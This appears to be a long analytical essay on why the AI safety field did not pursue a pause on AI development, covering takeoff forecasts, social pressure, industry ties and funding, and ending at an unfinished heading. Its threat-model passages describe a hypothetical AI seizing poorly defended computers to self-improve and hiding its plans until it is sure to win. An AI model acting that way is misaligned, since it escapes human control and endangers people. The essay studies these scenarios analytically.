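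Yudkowsky's guess that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer may still be right, since nobody has shown that this is impossible. But a pause can work as long as nobody knows how to build such a mind. How long that will last is uncertain, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. An agreement that lasted decades would have to keep lowering its limits on computing power, restrict research, or both. Training a system also takes far more hardware than running a copy of it, so counting chips works best before anyone has trained a system that others would want to steal.

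In 2012, Branwen pointed out how few chip factories there were, which already gave people reason to question the belief that AGI would need little computing power. By 2018 the growth in computing power was public, and one of the field's main employers had measured it. If that belief was why people ruled out a pause, they had good reason to reconsider about four years before the field became divided.

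### No time to see it coming

A second forecast concerned speed. In a post called "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the same researchers keep improving an AI at a constant rate *m*, its ability *y* grows in a straight line:

*y* = *mt*.

If the AI does the improving, and does it better as it becomes more able, then

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and so *y* grows in proportion to *e*^(*mt*).

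He expected the real curve to be more extreme than this. Either each improvement would lead to fewer new ones until the process fizzled out, or it would "go FOOM", the debate's term for an explosive rise. A smooth, gentle climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought would be a remarkable coincidence.

One of Yudkowsky's examples involves an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gains ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if it then improves itself only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement benefits from the extra machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it suddenly goes critical.

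If superintelligence arrives within weeks of the first impressive AI, the public and governments have no time to notice the danger and agree on a response. But Yudkowsky wrote that a two-year rise to superintelligence would support his main argument just as well. Hanson replied that if people could see such an AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult "but hardly unheard-of". So his case for expecting no public response depended on secrecy at least as much as on speed.

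At the 2011 debate, an audience member doubted that a team would stay secret, because developers have economic and social reasons to release partial results. Yudkowsky said, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

The audience member turned out to be right about the leading companies. These companies need customers and investors to pay for their computers, so they cannot work unseen. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for four years the public has been able to talk to increasingly capable AI systems that are not superintelligent. This early public experience with powerful AI matters most for a pause. A sudden jump could still happen, especially as AI takes over more of AI research. Even in 2008, Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might take years to reach the critical point.

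Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that a visible period would help. In a written discussion in September 2021, he told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety, that a capable AI would hide its plans until it was almost sure to win, so people would notice nothing wrong until they died. He also doubted that a smaller disaster would produce a useful response, pointing out that American institutions had changed very little after Covid-19 killed 600,000 people in the country. If he was right, years of contact with AI might convince people that it is powerful but not that it is dangerous.

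### Decades away

Many people outside the field, and some inside it, thought AGI was too distant to do anything about. In a study published in 2017, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Respondents asked about *occupations* gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every one within 121 years. When others were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 44 years. The large gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that the respondents had no firm forecast.

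The field's own timelines were shorter but still long. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky dismissing the hope of handing useful results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now". With AGI that far away, a campaign for a pause would have had no obvious target. In the same conversation, he said that civilisation did not seem to be making AI friendly on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

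Yet Yudkowsky never accepted that AGI being far off was a reason to wait. He wrote the best-known attack on that idea, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

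Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Experts can be badly wrong about technologies they are about to invent. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People further from the leading project know even less. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a high score on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. By 2021 Nate Soares, who led MIRI, counted Winograd schemas among the obstacles AI had overcome.

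Researchers could therefore dispute any sign short of AGI itself. Some would say that they still did not know how to build AGI, that their own work felt difficult, or that current systems lacked common sense. Yudkowsky concluded that people should start work on alignment at once. He borrowed an example from Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would wait twenty-five years before thinking about it.

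The same reasoning supports early work on a pause, because treaties take a long time to negotiate and people who wait for agreement that AGI is near may never get it. But the essay did not apply its reasoning to a pause, and another part of it counts against working on one. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine everyone agreeing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain time, and agreeing on the right policy for that situation. He expects this never to happen. A worldwide pause needs something very much like that agreement, while one person can do alignment research without it. Anyone persuaded by the essay therefore had good reason to act early and to choose work that did not depend on other people being persuaded.

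His prediction has held up better than his picture of how events would unfold. The essay treats an AI that seems "pretty smart in interaction and conversation" as already an AGI, but ChatGPT showed that this ability can arrive years before AGI. Still, conversation with AI has not settled the argument, and experts differ by decades over when AI will surpass people at everything. One of Dai's readers compares talking AI to smoke and says there is still no alarm.

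### The exchange of 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous, in an online chat room. MIRI published an edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, on 11 November. It is the clearest record of how he thought about a pause just before the field split.

The anonymous guest whom one of Dai's readers remembered asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook was mainly due to technical or social difficulties. Yudkowsky blamed the technical ones. He thought even a few major governments working together could hold off a fatal AGI for about two years at most, unless they were willing to go to nuclear war over it.

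When the questioner called this a failure of human coordination, Yudkowsky said he had not been considering a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He saw no chance that Earth would shut down its computing industry, as the world in his fiction had, and concluded that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

Both agreed that humanity would be safe from AGI if nobody built it. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he had already decided how much coordination was possible and was asking what remained to be done. In that answer, he therefore assumed that a lasting halt was out of reach and did little to show it.

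Later in the chat, a guest suggested that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so people might stop once they understood the danger. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would be eager to build one because they did not expect it to destroy the world. He imagined DeepMind getting there first and holding back. If China or France did not steal the code at once, another developer would catch up within a year. That developer might hold back too, particularly if it was Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI safety staff had helped found. But within two more years the technology would reach Facebook, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies stealing from one another.

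A guest then asked whether it was hopeless to stir up enough public fear to make all such projects difficult. Yudkowsky asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be "if we all die at the end". The guest answered that public hostility to genetically modifying humans had surely delayed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor model, because the hostility had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science abroad. He added that officials might instead tell a frightened public that their own country had to build AGI first. He said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy but could not see how it would end in victory.

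Yudkowsky was less absolute in a preface he added before publication. Andrew Critch had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible will not try. Yudkowsky wrote that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that it was better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

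In the chat, he also revised two of the forecasts from 2008. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple AI systems could be and how quickly they improved with more computing power. He also now found it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence before any explosive rise, though he added, "It's not clear that this helps anything."

The test of dates is fairly clear here. Yudkowsky had become more open to a slower takeoff and had seen how much computing power mattered, yet he was no more hopeful about a halt. He now based his pessimism on rivals catching up quickly, theft, and his belief that alignment was too hard for a short delay to help. His growing despair about alignment may have offset the better news about takeoff. But he still imagined hobbyists building AGI within a few years of DeepMind doing so, which makes more sense if AGI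 is cheap to build.

### The danger of attention

Some in the field also worried that talking about AI would increase the danger. One worry was that sharing a technical idea might help somebody build AGI sooner. Yudkowsky described the time remaining as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing, because publication earns them status and higher salaries. He wanted DeepMind to promote people who kept their discoveries secret. The other worry was that powerful people might decide to build AGI if they learned how important it could be. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky was unsure whether to invite more attention from national security officials.

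Only the second worry counts strongly against campaigning for a pause, since a campaigner does not need to explain how to build anything. That worry had some basis. OpenAI's founders started another AGI company partly in response to warnings about superintelligence, and one of Dai's readers cites this as a good reason for MIRI to have avoided publicity.

But the field discussed superintelligence publicly. Bostrom wrote a bestseller about it, and the Future of Life Institute collected thousands of signatures on an open letter. Readers had already learned that a superintelligence could decide the future of humanity, which was the fact most likely to tempt them to build one. Adding that nobody should build one yet would hardly have increased the temptation. The worry about attracting attention helps explain why MIRI kept its research secret, but not why people who were already speaking in public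 didn't mention a pause. As of late 2026, every major government knows about AI, so keeping quiet would now avoid little attention.

### Hardware that piles up

The last of these arguments is that a pause is possible but would backfire. If developers stop training larger systems while chips keep getting better, computing power accumulates, and the first developer to resume can make a much bigger jump. People call this a hardware overhang.

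Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. After a ten-year pause, or five doublings, the same budget would buy 32 times as much. Developers might then skip all the intermediate systems, which society would otherwise have encountered one at a time and whose failures it could have learned from.

Yudkowsky used a version of the idea in 2008. He thought computers were already so far ahead of AI theory that the right discovery would cause "a huge, discontinuous jolt". In the 2011 debate, Hanson similarly argued that brain emulation would bring the most sudden change if computing was already cheap when the last missing piece arrived, though he considered that unlikely. The same reasoning easily applies to a pause, although neither man was discussing one.

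The objection is strong against an agreement that restricts only training, but much weaker if the agreement also limits the production of advanced chips, as Branwen's 2012 essay suggested governments could do. A pause would probably also reduce spending on new chips, because the race to train larger systems is a major reason companies buy them. Some demand would remain if people kept using existing AI, and an agreement on chips would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. The objection is therefore a good reason to design a pause carefully and lift it gradually. It doesn't show that continuing is safer, because a few more years of visible progress help only if people use them to learn how to control AI. No coordinated pause has yet tested any of this.

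### Those who expected something else

Dai's main counterexample to explanations of this kind is Paul Christiano, who worked with MIRI on mathematical logic in the early 2010s, later led alignment research at OpenAI, and was prominent on LessWrong throughout. Christiano did not expect a sudden jump from a hidden project. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he argued that slightly less capable AI would transform the economy before the most powerful kind arrived. Specifically, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Many safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI came to hold similar views as systems based on large neural networks improved. Yet, as Dai points out, no significant movement for a pause appeared among them before 2022.

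Yudkowsky was still arguing with this group in late 2021. MIRI published his responses to Christiano's essay and a conversation between the two. Richard Ngo, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, criticised Yudkowsky's early writings on self-improving AI in a discussion with him. According to a summary in *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Ngo expected AI to gradually automate more and more tasks, with a fairly long period in which people could study systems that were not yet frightening. Such a period would have surprised Yudkowsky.

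These researchers expected years of warning, with AI already changing the economy, which are roughly the conditions that make a pause practical. If Yudkowsky's forecasts had been the only obstacle to a pause, these researchers should have been the first to propose one.

Expecting a gradual takeoff can also discourage people from seeking a pause, but for other reasons. People who expect to learn from each generation of AI are more hopeful about solving alignment along the way, and stopping would deprive them of the systems they want to study. They may also expect governments to act once the danger becomes obvious, and so see no need to campaign for a pause yet. Yudkowsky thought a pause would fail, whereas someone with Ngo's expectations might think it unnecessary or too early.

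Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave reasons of this sort in response to AI Impacts' essay on slowing down AI, and none of them depends on a fast takeoff or on someone building AI in a basement. He thought that slowing down could build up an overhang in both hardware and algorithms. He also thought it was likely to hold back careful developers most, because public pressure might bind the companies with safety teams but not those that denied they were building AGI. Finally, he thought his limited time was better spent on alignment.

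Another of Dai's readers suggests that the early assumptions worked less as explicit arguments than as "hidden steering vectors" that kept people from considering a pause. On this view, newcomers could reject Yudkowsky's forecasts and still inherit a list of problems shaped by them. That would fit the dates, but it is hard to test. It also no longer relies on sincere beliefs about the technology alone, because it has to explain why people who had changed their minds about the technology did not reconsider the plan.

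## Did social pressure inside the field keep the option off the table?

Many people rejected Yudkowsky's forecasts but still kept to roughly his plan. Perhaps the plan had become the norm in the field, and anyone who questioned it would have lost friends, allies or standing. This is hard to prove because people seldom write down ideas they were too embarrassed to propose. Most of the evidence is testimony from 2022 or later, much of it from people who had already come to disagree with the plan.

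### Katja Grace's diagnosis

Katja Grace gave the fullest account in "Let's think about slowing down AI", the December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She opened with a parody of a conversation she had been hearing for years. In it, some people propose to build a godlike, perfectly good AI before anyone builds a deadly one. Others say this sounds ambitious. Fifteen years later the first group gives up, and the others ask whether somebody should try to stop the deadly AI instead. The first group replies that they may be arrogant but they "aren't delusional", because stopping it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

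Grace objected that people treated enormous difficulty as a reason for enormous effort in alignment research, but as a reason to stop thinking about slowing AI down. If Yudkowsky had approached technical work the way people approached slowing AI down, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up, and there would be no AI safety community.

Katja Grace used "slowing down" to mean reducing the pace of AI progress in general, moving effort from risky work to other work, or halting some kinds of work until people were confident of their safety. She acknowledged that the field took parts of this seriously under other names, such as differential technological development, but she did not see anyone openly trying to slow AI *now*. The forum user peterhartree (2022) shared her essay in *Katja Grace*, and Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, replied within hours that many of her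 measures were already under way and that some of them would not really slow AI. But he agreed that relatively little work was being done on reducing the rate of progress itself.

Much of the essay answers objections, including the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace replied that people do it all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. These cases are encouraging, but they differ from AI because no government feared that a rival would use vaccines or cloning to take over the world.

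Grace also denied that coordination requires something like a world government. She pointed out that almost nobody eats sand, because nobody gains by it. Similarly, if advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might be enough to deter most of them. This would work only on developers who believe in the danger, and Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that many did not. Grace was more hopeful. She noted that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and that she had never had trouble discussing the risk with strangers, including Uber drivers. However, somebody who puts the risk at 5% may still decide to build advanced AI.

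Whether they should depends on what they expect their rivals to do. Grace compared three simple games between two players. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all ten units of the other's property. In the second game, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. In the third, that disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. One player's average results are:

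| | Arms race | Certain disaster | 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the other player does, each player is better off building in the arms race and worse off building when disaster is certain. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each does best by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

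If the risk of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth

9(1 − *p*) − 11*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

which is negative once *p* exceeds 45%. Few people in the field put the risk much higher than that, so these numbers might seem to favour racing. But Grace made the numbers up, and extinction is surely far worse than losing an arms race. If it costs 100 units instead of ten, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once the risk exceeds about 8%, which is within the range that the surveyed researchers gave. The games show that a person who says "it's a race" still has to show which kind of race it is.

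Grace disagreed with people who thought a delay of a year or two was worthless, because one extra year gives humanity eight billion more person-years, and politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020. She was not very worried about ignorant regulators, because slowing an industry takes less understanding than improving it. She left other arguments open, including the argument that faster progress now might be smoother and therefore safer.

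She suspected that less flattering motives lay behind the stated objections: some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from death, and some disliked conflict and felt that asking others to stop their work was hostile. She also noticed a habit of treating any obstacle as either absolute or useless, so that a temporary delay counts as no delay. Yudkowsky's questions in 2021 about the point of a three-month or two-year delay fit this description well.

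Grace thought there had been "a quasi-taboo" on the subject, but added that a taboo would need explaining too. She said some of her diagnoses might be unfair and stressed that she had seen only one corner of a large community. Weak objections also don't necessarily indicate social pressure, because people can sincerely believe weak arguments, particularly ones they have had little reason to examine.

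### Deference in a small community

A field that takes its ideas from a few writers can lose an option just because those writers dismissed it, even if nobody forbids it. Newcomers read the same essays, learn which plans serious people discuss, and look for jobs working on one of those plans.

McLean's interviews give this some support. He put a standard list of questions to 17 specialists and asked them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. He selected them for varied opinions and backgrounds, for seniority, and for being easy to reach. The last question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes or was making any now. These answers bear on the neglect of a pause:

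| Mistake | Interviewees who named it |
|---|---|
| The community is too insular | 8 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| People think too little for themselves | 4 |
| The community is too cosy with the leading AI companies | 3 |
| It underrated public outreach and policy | 3 |
| Advocating a pause is bad | 3 |

The counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

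Alex Turner complained to McLean of "hero worship", and Ole Jorgensen thought that many people defer to others without realising it. People who called the field insular meant different things, including poor relations with AI ethics researchers, too little contact with universities, neglect of the social sciences, and jargon that puts outsiders off. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that members wanted to work only with people who shared their views.

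Deference explains how an opinion spreads better than it explains why the field's leaders held it. McLean lists Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom among the people others deferred to. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed sharply about how AI would develop, and a newcomer could side with either, but none of the three was campaigning for a pause.

In the spring of 2023 Yudkowsky publicly called for a worldwide shutdown, which provides a rough test of his influence. McLean interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024. Only one spoke in favour of a pause, and three thought advocating one was a mistake. None of the 17 were from MIRI, so the sample probably underrepresents Yudkowsky's followers. Even so, if the whole field had been following his strategy, more of the interviewees should have changed their minds when he did.

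### Politics, reputation and taste

Jamie Bernardi told McLean that the field neglected policy because rationalists, the community around LessWrong, mistrust governments, doubt that people can solve coordination problems, and dislike consensus views. LessWrong users often call politics "the mind-killer" to cut political digressions short. But by the late 2010s the field was paying researchers to study treaties and arms races, even though it avoided campaigning.

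People had practical reasons to avoid public campaigning. In the discussion of *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, someone who had interviewed policy staff while assessing grants said the staff feared "poisoning the well". Enthusiastic amateurs might take a sensible proposal to congressional staff and make fools of themselves. When experts brought a similar proposal six months later, officials would already associate it with the amateurs. A participant in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* accepted that public advocacy carries risks but pointed out that avoiding it does too, since technical research may achieve too little too slowly. Caution about campaigning was reasonable, but people also needed to weigh the risks of not campaigning.

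Reputation mattered as well. Grace noticed that people who appreciate what technology has done for humanity find it painful to appear to side with the Luddites. She also thought that people who heard "slow down AI" imagined sabotage or terrorism, when the proposal might be as dull as lobbying companies to agree on when to hold back a model. One LessWrong reader compared the inhibition to how it feels to ask a stranger an inane question.

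Social pressure may have mattered even to people who had spent years saying in public that machines might kill everyone and that they hoped to build a benevolent superintelligence first. Those claims made them look strange mostly to outsiders, while a campaign against AI development risked making them look bad to programmers, scientists and fellow technology enthusiasts, whose respect they probably valued more.

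People in the field may also have favoured technical work because they enjoyed it, rather than out of fear. Grace wrote that working out how to build a mind from mathematics is deep and fascinating, and that it can be hard to feel one should stay out of it. Elmore, less kindly, thought that people in AI safety unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical, and had talked themselves into believing that the work they enjoyed was also the best way to save the world. Their best defence is that a gifted mathematician may be a poor lobbyist, so people who were good at technical work were right to do it. The field also attracted people with these tastes, so they could all have preferred research without anyone pressing them to. But neither taste nor talent explains why governance researchers, who had chosen to work on politics, also wrote mostly about how to build AI carefully.

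### The alliance with AI companies

From the mid-2010s, people in AI safety had another reason not to call for a pause, because they wanted AI researchers on their side. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this position in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten also known as "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". He compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil company employees and environmentalists went to the same parties and sometimes swapped jobs. AI safety supporters had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams worked inside the two biggest companies building AI.

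Alexander said the question readers asked him most was why the movement did not fight the AI companies. He answered that a campaign to shame them would do the most harm to the companies most sensitive to criticism. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook, whose chief executive called warnings about human extinction irresponsible. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He added that laws binding every American company would not solve the problem, because China might then reach it in 2048.

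He also listed what the movement would lose. The companies paid for good safety research and gave safety teams access to their newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also help draft regulation, or slow down voluntarily near the end, as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had sometimes suggested he would.

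Much of this argument depends on dates that Alexander admitted he had invented. If the choice was between 2030 and 2060, he wrote, thirty more years of alignment research might matter more than which company won. His strongest points are also much weaker against an agreement that binds everyone than against a hostile campaign aimed at a few companies. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard to reach, but when policy researchers asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point.

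Grace replied that asking for caution does not betray AI researchers, because most of them don't want to destroy the world and many already believe the danger is real. She thought the word "defection" gave a moral advantage to the people taking the risk. She added that even if a campaign would spoil the safety community's friendships, somebody outside it could run the campaign. This is her best answer to Alexander, but hardly anyone outside the field was thinking about superintelligence at the time, so it is unclear who would have started one.

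A LessWrong reader said they had argued along similar lines to Alexander for years. They pointed out that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists nearly all agree on the danger. In AI, the recognised experts mostly worked on building it, as if the only climate experts were petroleum engineers. The reader therefore wanted to win over the industry before anybody called for a ban. They later changed their mind because AGI began to look about ten years closer, and because it no longer seemed safe to assume that a ban would become easier as the danger grew more obvious.

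This is some of the clearest evidence that people held back on purpose. The reader had thought about a ban, discussed it with others on and off for five years, and decided it was too early to ask for one.

It is harder to show that friendship itself kept people quiet. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too cosy with the companies. Daniel Filan made the same comparison as Alexander, saying that something would seem wrong if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. But he also thought a movement needs some people working inside an industry and others putting pressure on it from outside. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, says that people building AI and people trying to make it safe are close because both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI is the best tool for reaching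 it. If so, the friendships may have resulted from this agreement more than they caused it.

In 2005 the field had no allies at AI companies to lose, and its members already preferred building a safe AI to preventing a dangerous one. The wish to keep such allies may have helped preserve that strategy after 2015, but it cannot explain why the field first adopted it.

### The charge of hidden beliefs

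Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, made a harsher accusation in October 2023. They wrote that they had talked about a pause with many people in AI safety, business and politics, and kept hearing that stopping progress towards AGI would be wonderful but was not feasible. Asking for it, these people reasoned, would make them sound extreme and weaken their influence on things that were feasible. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people therefore kept quiet about it, while taking care never to say anything false.

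Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain. They also thought it was self-defeating. People had often told them that most of the AI safety community did not want a stop, and Leahy and Gabe blamed this on people who wanted one but would not say so publicly. Their silence made a stop look extreme, which in turn kept them quiet.

Their main example was the response to responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous, and to stop scaling up if it cannot. They accused people of loudly praising these policies while privately believing that a saner world would stop altogether, and described Christiano's silence as the most conspicuous.

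Christiano had just written in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a long, global and well-enforced pause, including limits on producing some computing hardware, would reduce the risk significantly. But he thought it would have other drawbacks, and that governments were unlikely to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure that a pause in the West alone would help. In reply to the accusation, he said that he had never hidden his views and that he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer.

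Other readers objected to the word "lying". One compared the situation to a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. This is honest as long as the person doesn't hide that they would prefer $20. Another suspected that many of the accused did not believe what Leahy and Gabe attributed to them, and worried that people would treat sincere disagreement as dishonesty. A third said that a general pause would be bad policy.

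Still, the charge had some basis. The writer who had interviewed policy staff reported that many of them talked about AI-designed biological weapons even though they worried more about AI taking over. They considered the weapons a real danger, and they expected officials to take them more seriously than a takeover. Some also pressed newcomers to be as careful about what they said. The writer admitted having far less government experience than the people being criticised, and had met one policy worker who wanted different groups to argue for different things.

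Holden Karnofsky's position was similar to Christiano's. After several people told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause, he wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he would have the world pause at once if it were up to him, though he was unsure whether a partial pause would be good. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. So at least two of the field's most influential people thought a global pause desirable in principle, though they worked on and campaigned for something they considered more achievable.

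All of these statements date from after ChatGPT's release, when politicians had begun to ask about AI and people had more to gain or lose by their answers. They show that tactical silence occurred in 2023, but not how common it was in 2015.

### Silence or disagreement?

The public record can look the same whether people considered a pause and rejected it, favoured one and kept quiet, or dismissed the idea before giving it much thought. Leahy and Gabe accused people of keeping quiet. Grace mostly thought that people had dismissed the idea too quickly, which requires no dishonesty.

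Some people in the field rejected a pause openly. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom Grace quotes, argued that faster progress in AI might make the world safer overall, since advanced AI could help with other catastrophic risks. He was probably not hiding support for a pause, since people who do that don't usually publish arguments for faster progress.

Reactions to the first public proposals in 2022 give evidence both for and against social pressure. *Slowing Down AI*, a LessWrong topic page, lists 679 points for an April 2022 post by a user called lc about persuading leading AI researchers to stop, and 551 for Grace's essay. Their popularity is what one would expect if many readers had been waiting for somebody else to speak, but people kept voting after ChatGPT came out, and readers also vote for posts they merely find interesting. In the comments on lc's post, some people described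 feeling inhibited about the subject. Others had discussed it freely for years or were surprised that it got so little discussion. One participant withdrew the word "taboo" but said that raising the idea had met with "a lot of weird resistance".

Better evidence is that the field divided once it became respectable to support a pause. If most of the field had secretly wanted one, nearly everyone should have come out for it then. In 2025, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* described one camp that tends to support voluntary commitments by companies and another that wants binding safety standards. Many people therefore did disagree with a pause, and still disagreed when it was much easier to support one. The minority who supported a pause may still have kept quiet earlier, and social pressure may have stopped others from thinking the question through.

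Even people close to the field cannot always tell these cases apart. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls for more money for policies that would reduce extinction risk, but says it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy disagreed with such policies or just felt uncomfortable going beyond accepted opinion.

Private records from before 2022 would help most. Emails or minutes in which people endorsed a pause and then decided not to mention it would show suppression. Records of the same people working through the idea and rejecting it would show disagreement. If the records hardly mentioned a pause, Grace's account would look the most likely. It would also help to know whether anyone lost a job, a grant or an invitation after proposing a pause, although a strong enough taboo would leave few such cases because nobody would risk proposing one.

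A confidential survey can also separate what people believe from what they are willing to say. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people with knowledge of AI governance, 107 of whom replied, what overall plan they would propose for getting through the development of advanced AI and how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals. One of the researchers later regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT, but the timing is nearly ideal for this question. Comparing the answers with what the same people had published would give the best available estimate of how much support for a pause was hidden. Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results on request but limits what readers may pass on.

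## Did money and careers shape the strategy?

People may also keep quiet about an idea if voicing it could lose them a grant or a job. By 2022 a few donors were paying for most of the AI safety work done outside companies, and some of them had invested in AI companies or had close ties to people there. These pressures might explain why the field kept its strategy, but they can hardly explain why the field adopted it, because the strategy is older than nearly all of the money.

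### Who paid

Between 1998 and 2002, Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity", *Creating Friendly AI* and other works on designing a superhuman AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2004, raising money was still among the plans of the institute (MIRI). Its early donors included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Thiel's foundation and Tallinn at about $1.6 million each over the institute's history. Their combined total is roughly what the entire field spent in 2015. The list also includes Brian Tomasik, at $26,010, which fits his suspicion that MIRI's research was worth more than work on international cooperation.

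Estimates of the field's total spending are rough, and they don't all count the same things:

| Year | Estimated spending on AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) |
| 2019 | about $40 million |
| 2020 | $10–50 million |

The figures up to 2017 come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) and include guesses about safety staff at companies. The later figures appear in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours made the 2019 estimate, which covers only money from effective altruists. Toby Ord made the 2020 estimate.

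Elon Musk made the first really large gift. In January 2015, just after the Puerto Rico conference, he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, more than five times what the field had spent in 2014. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money was for technical AI research and the rest was for subjects such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Fortune (2015) reported that the institute awarded about $7 million of grants that July. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

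Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, soon became by far the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, it has given AI safety about $336 million, or 12% of its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, has given about $53 million since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has given about $10 million. The FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, gave about $32 million between February and August 2022, then closed in November when his exchange went bankrupt.

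Open Philanthropy's share of those four totals is

336 ÷ (336 + 53 + 32 + 10) = 78%.

Although the totals include some grants made after 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than half of its total in 2023 alone, so Open Philanthropy's share of the earlier money was probably at least as high. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $13.2 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy's share is much lower if the companies' own safety teams are included. Those teams cost perhaps $32 million in 2023, which would bring its share for that year down to about 40%.

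These figures also leave out some large gifts of cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper and gave MIRI about $4 million. An anonymous donor gave MIRI another $15.6 million that year.

### The OpenAI grant

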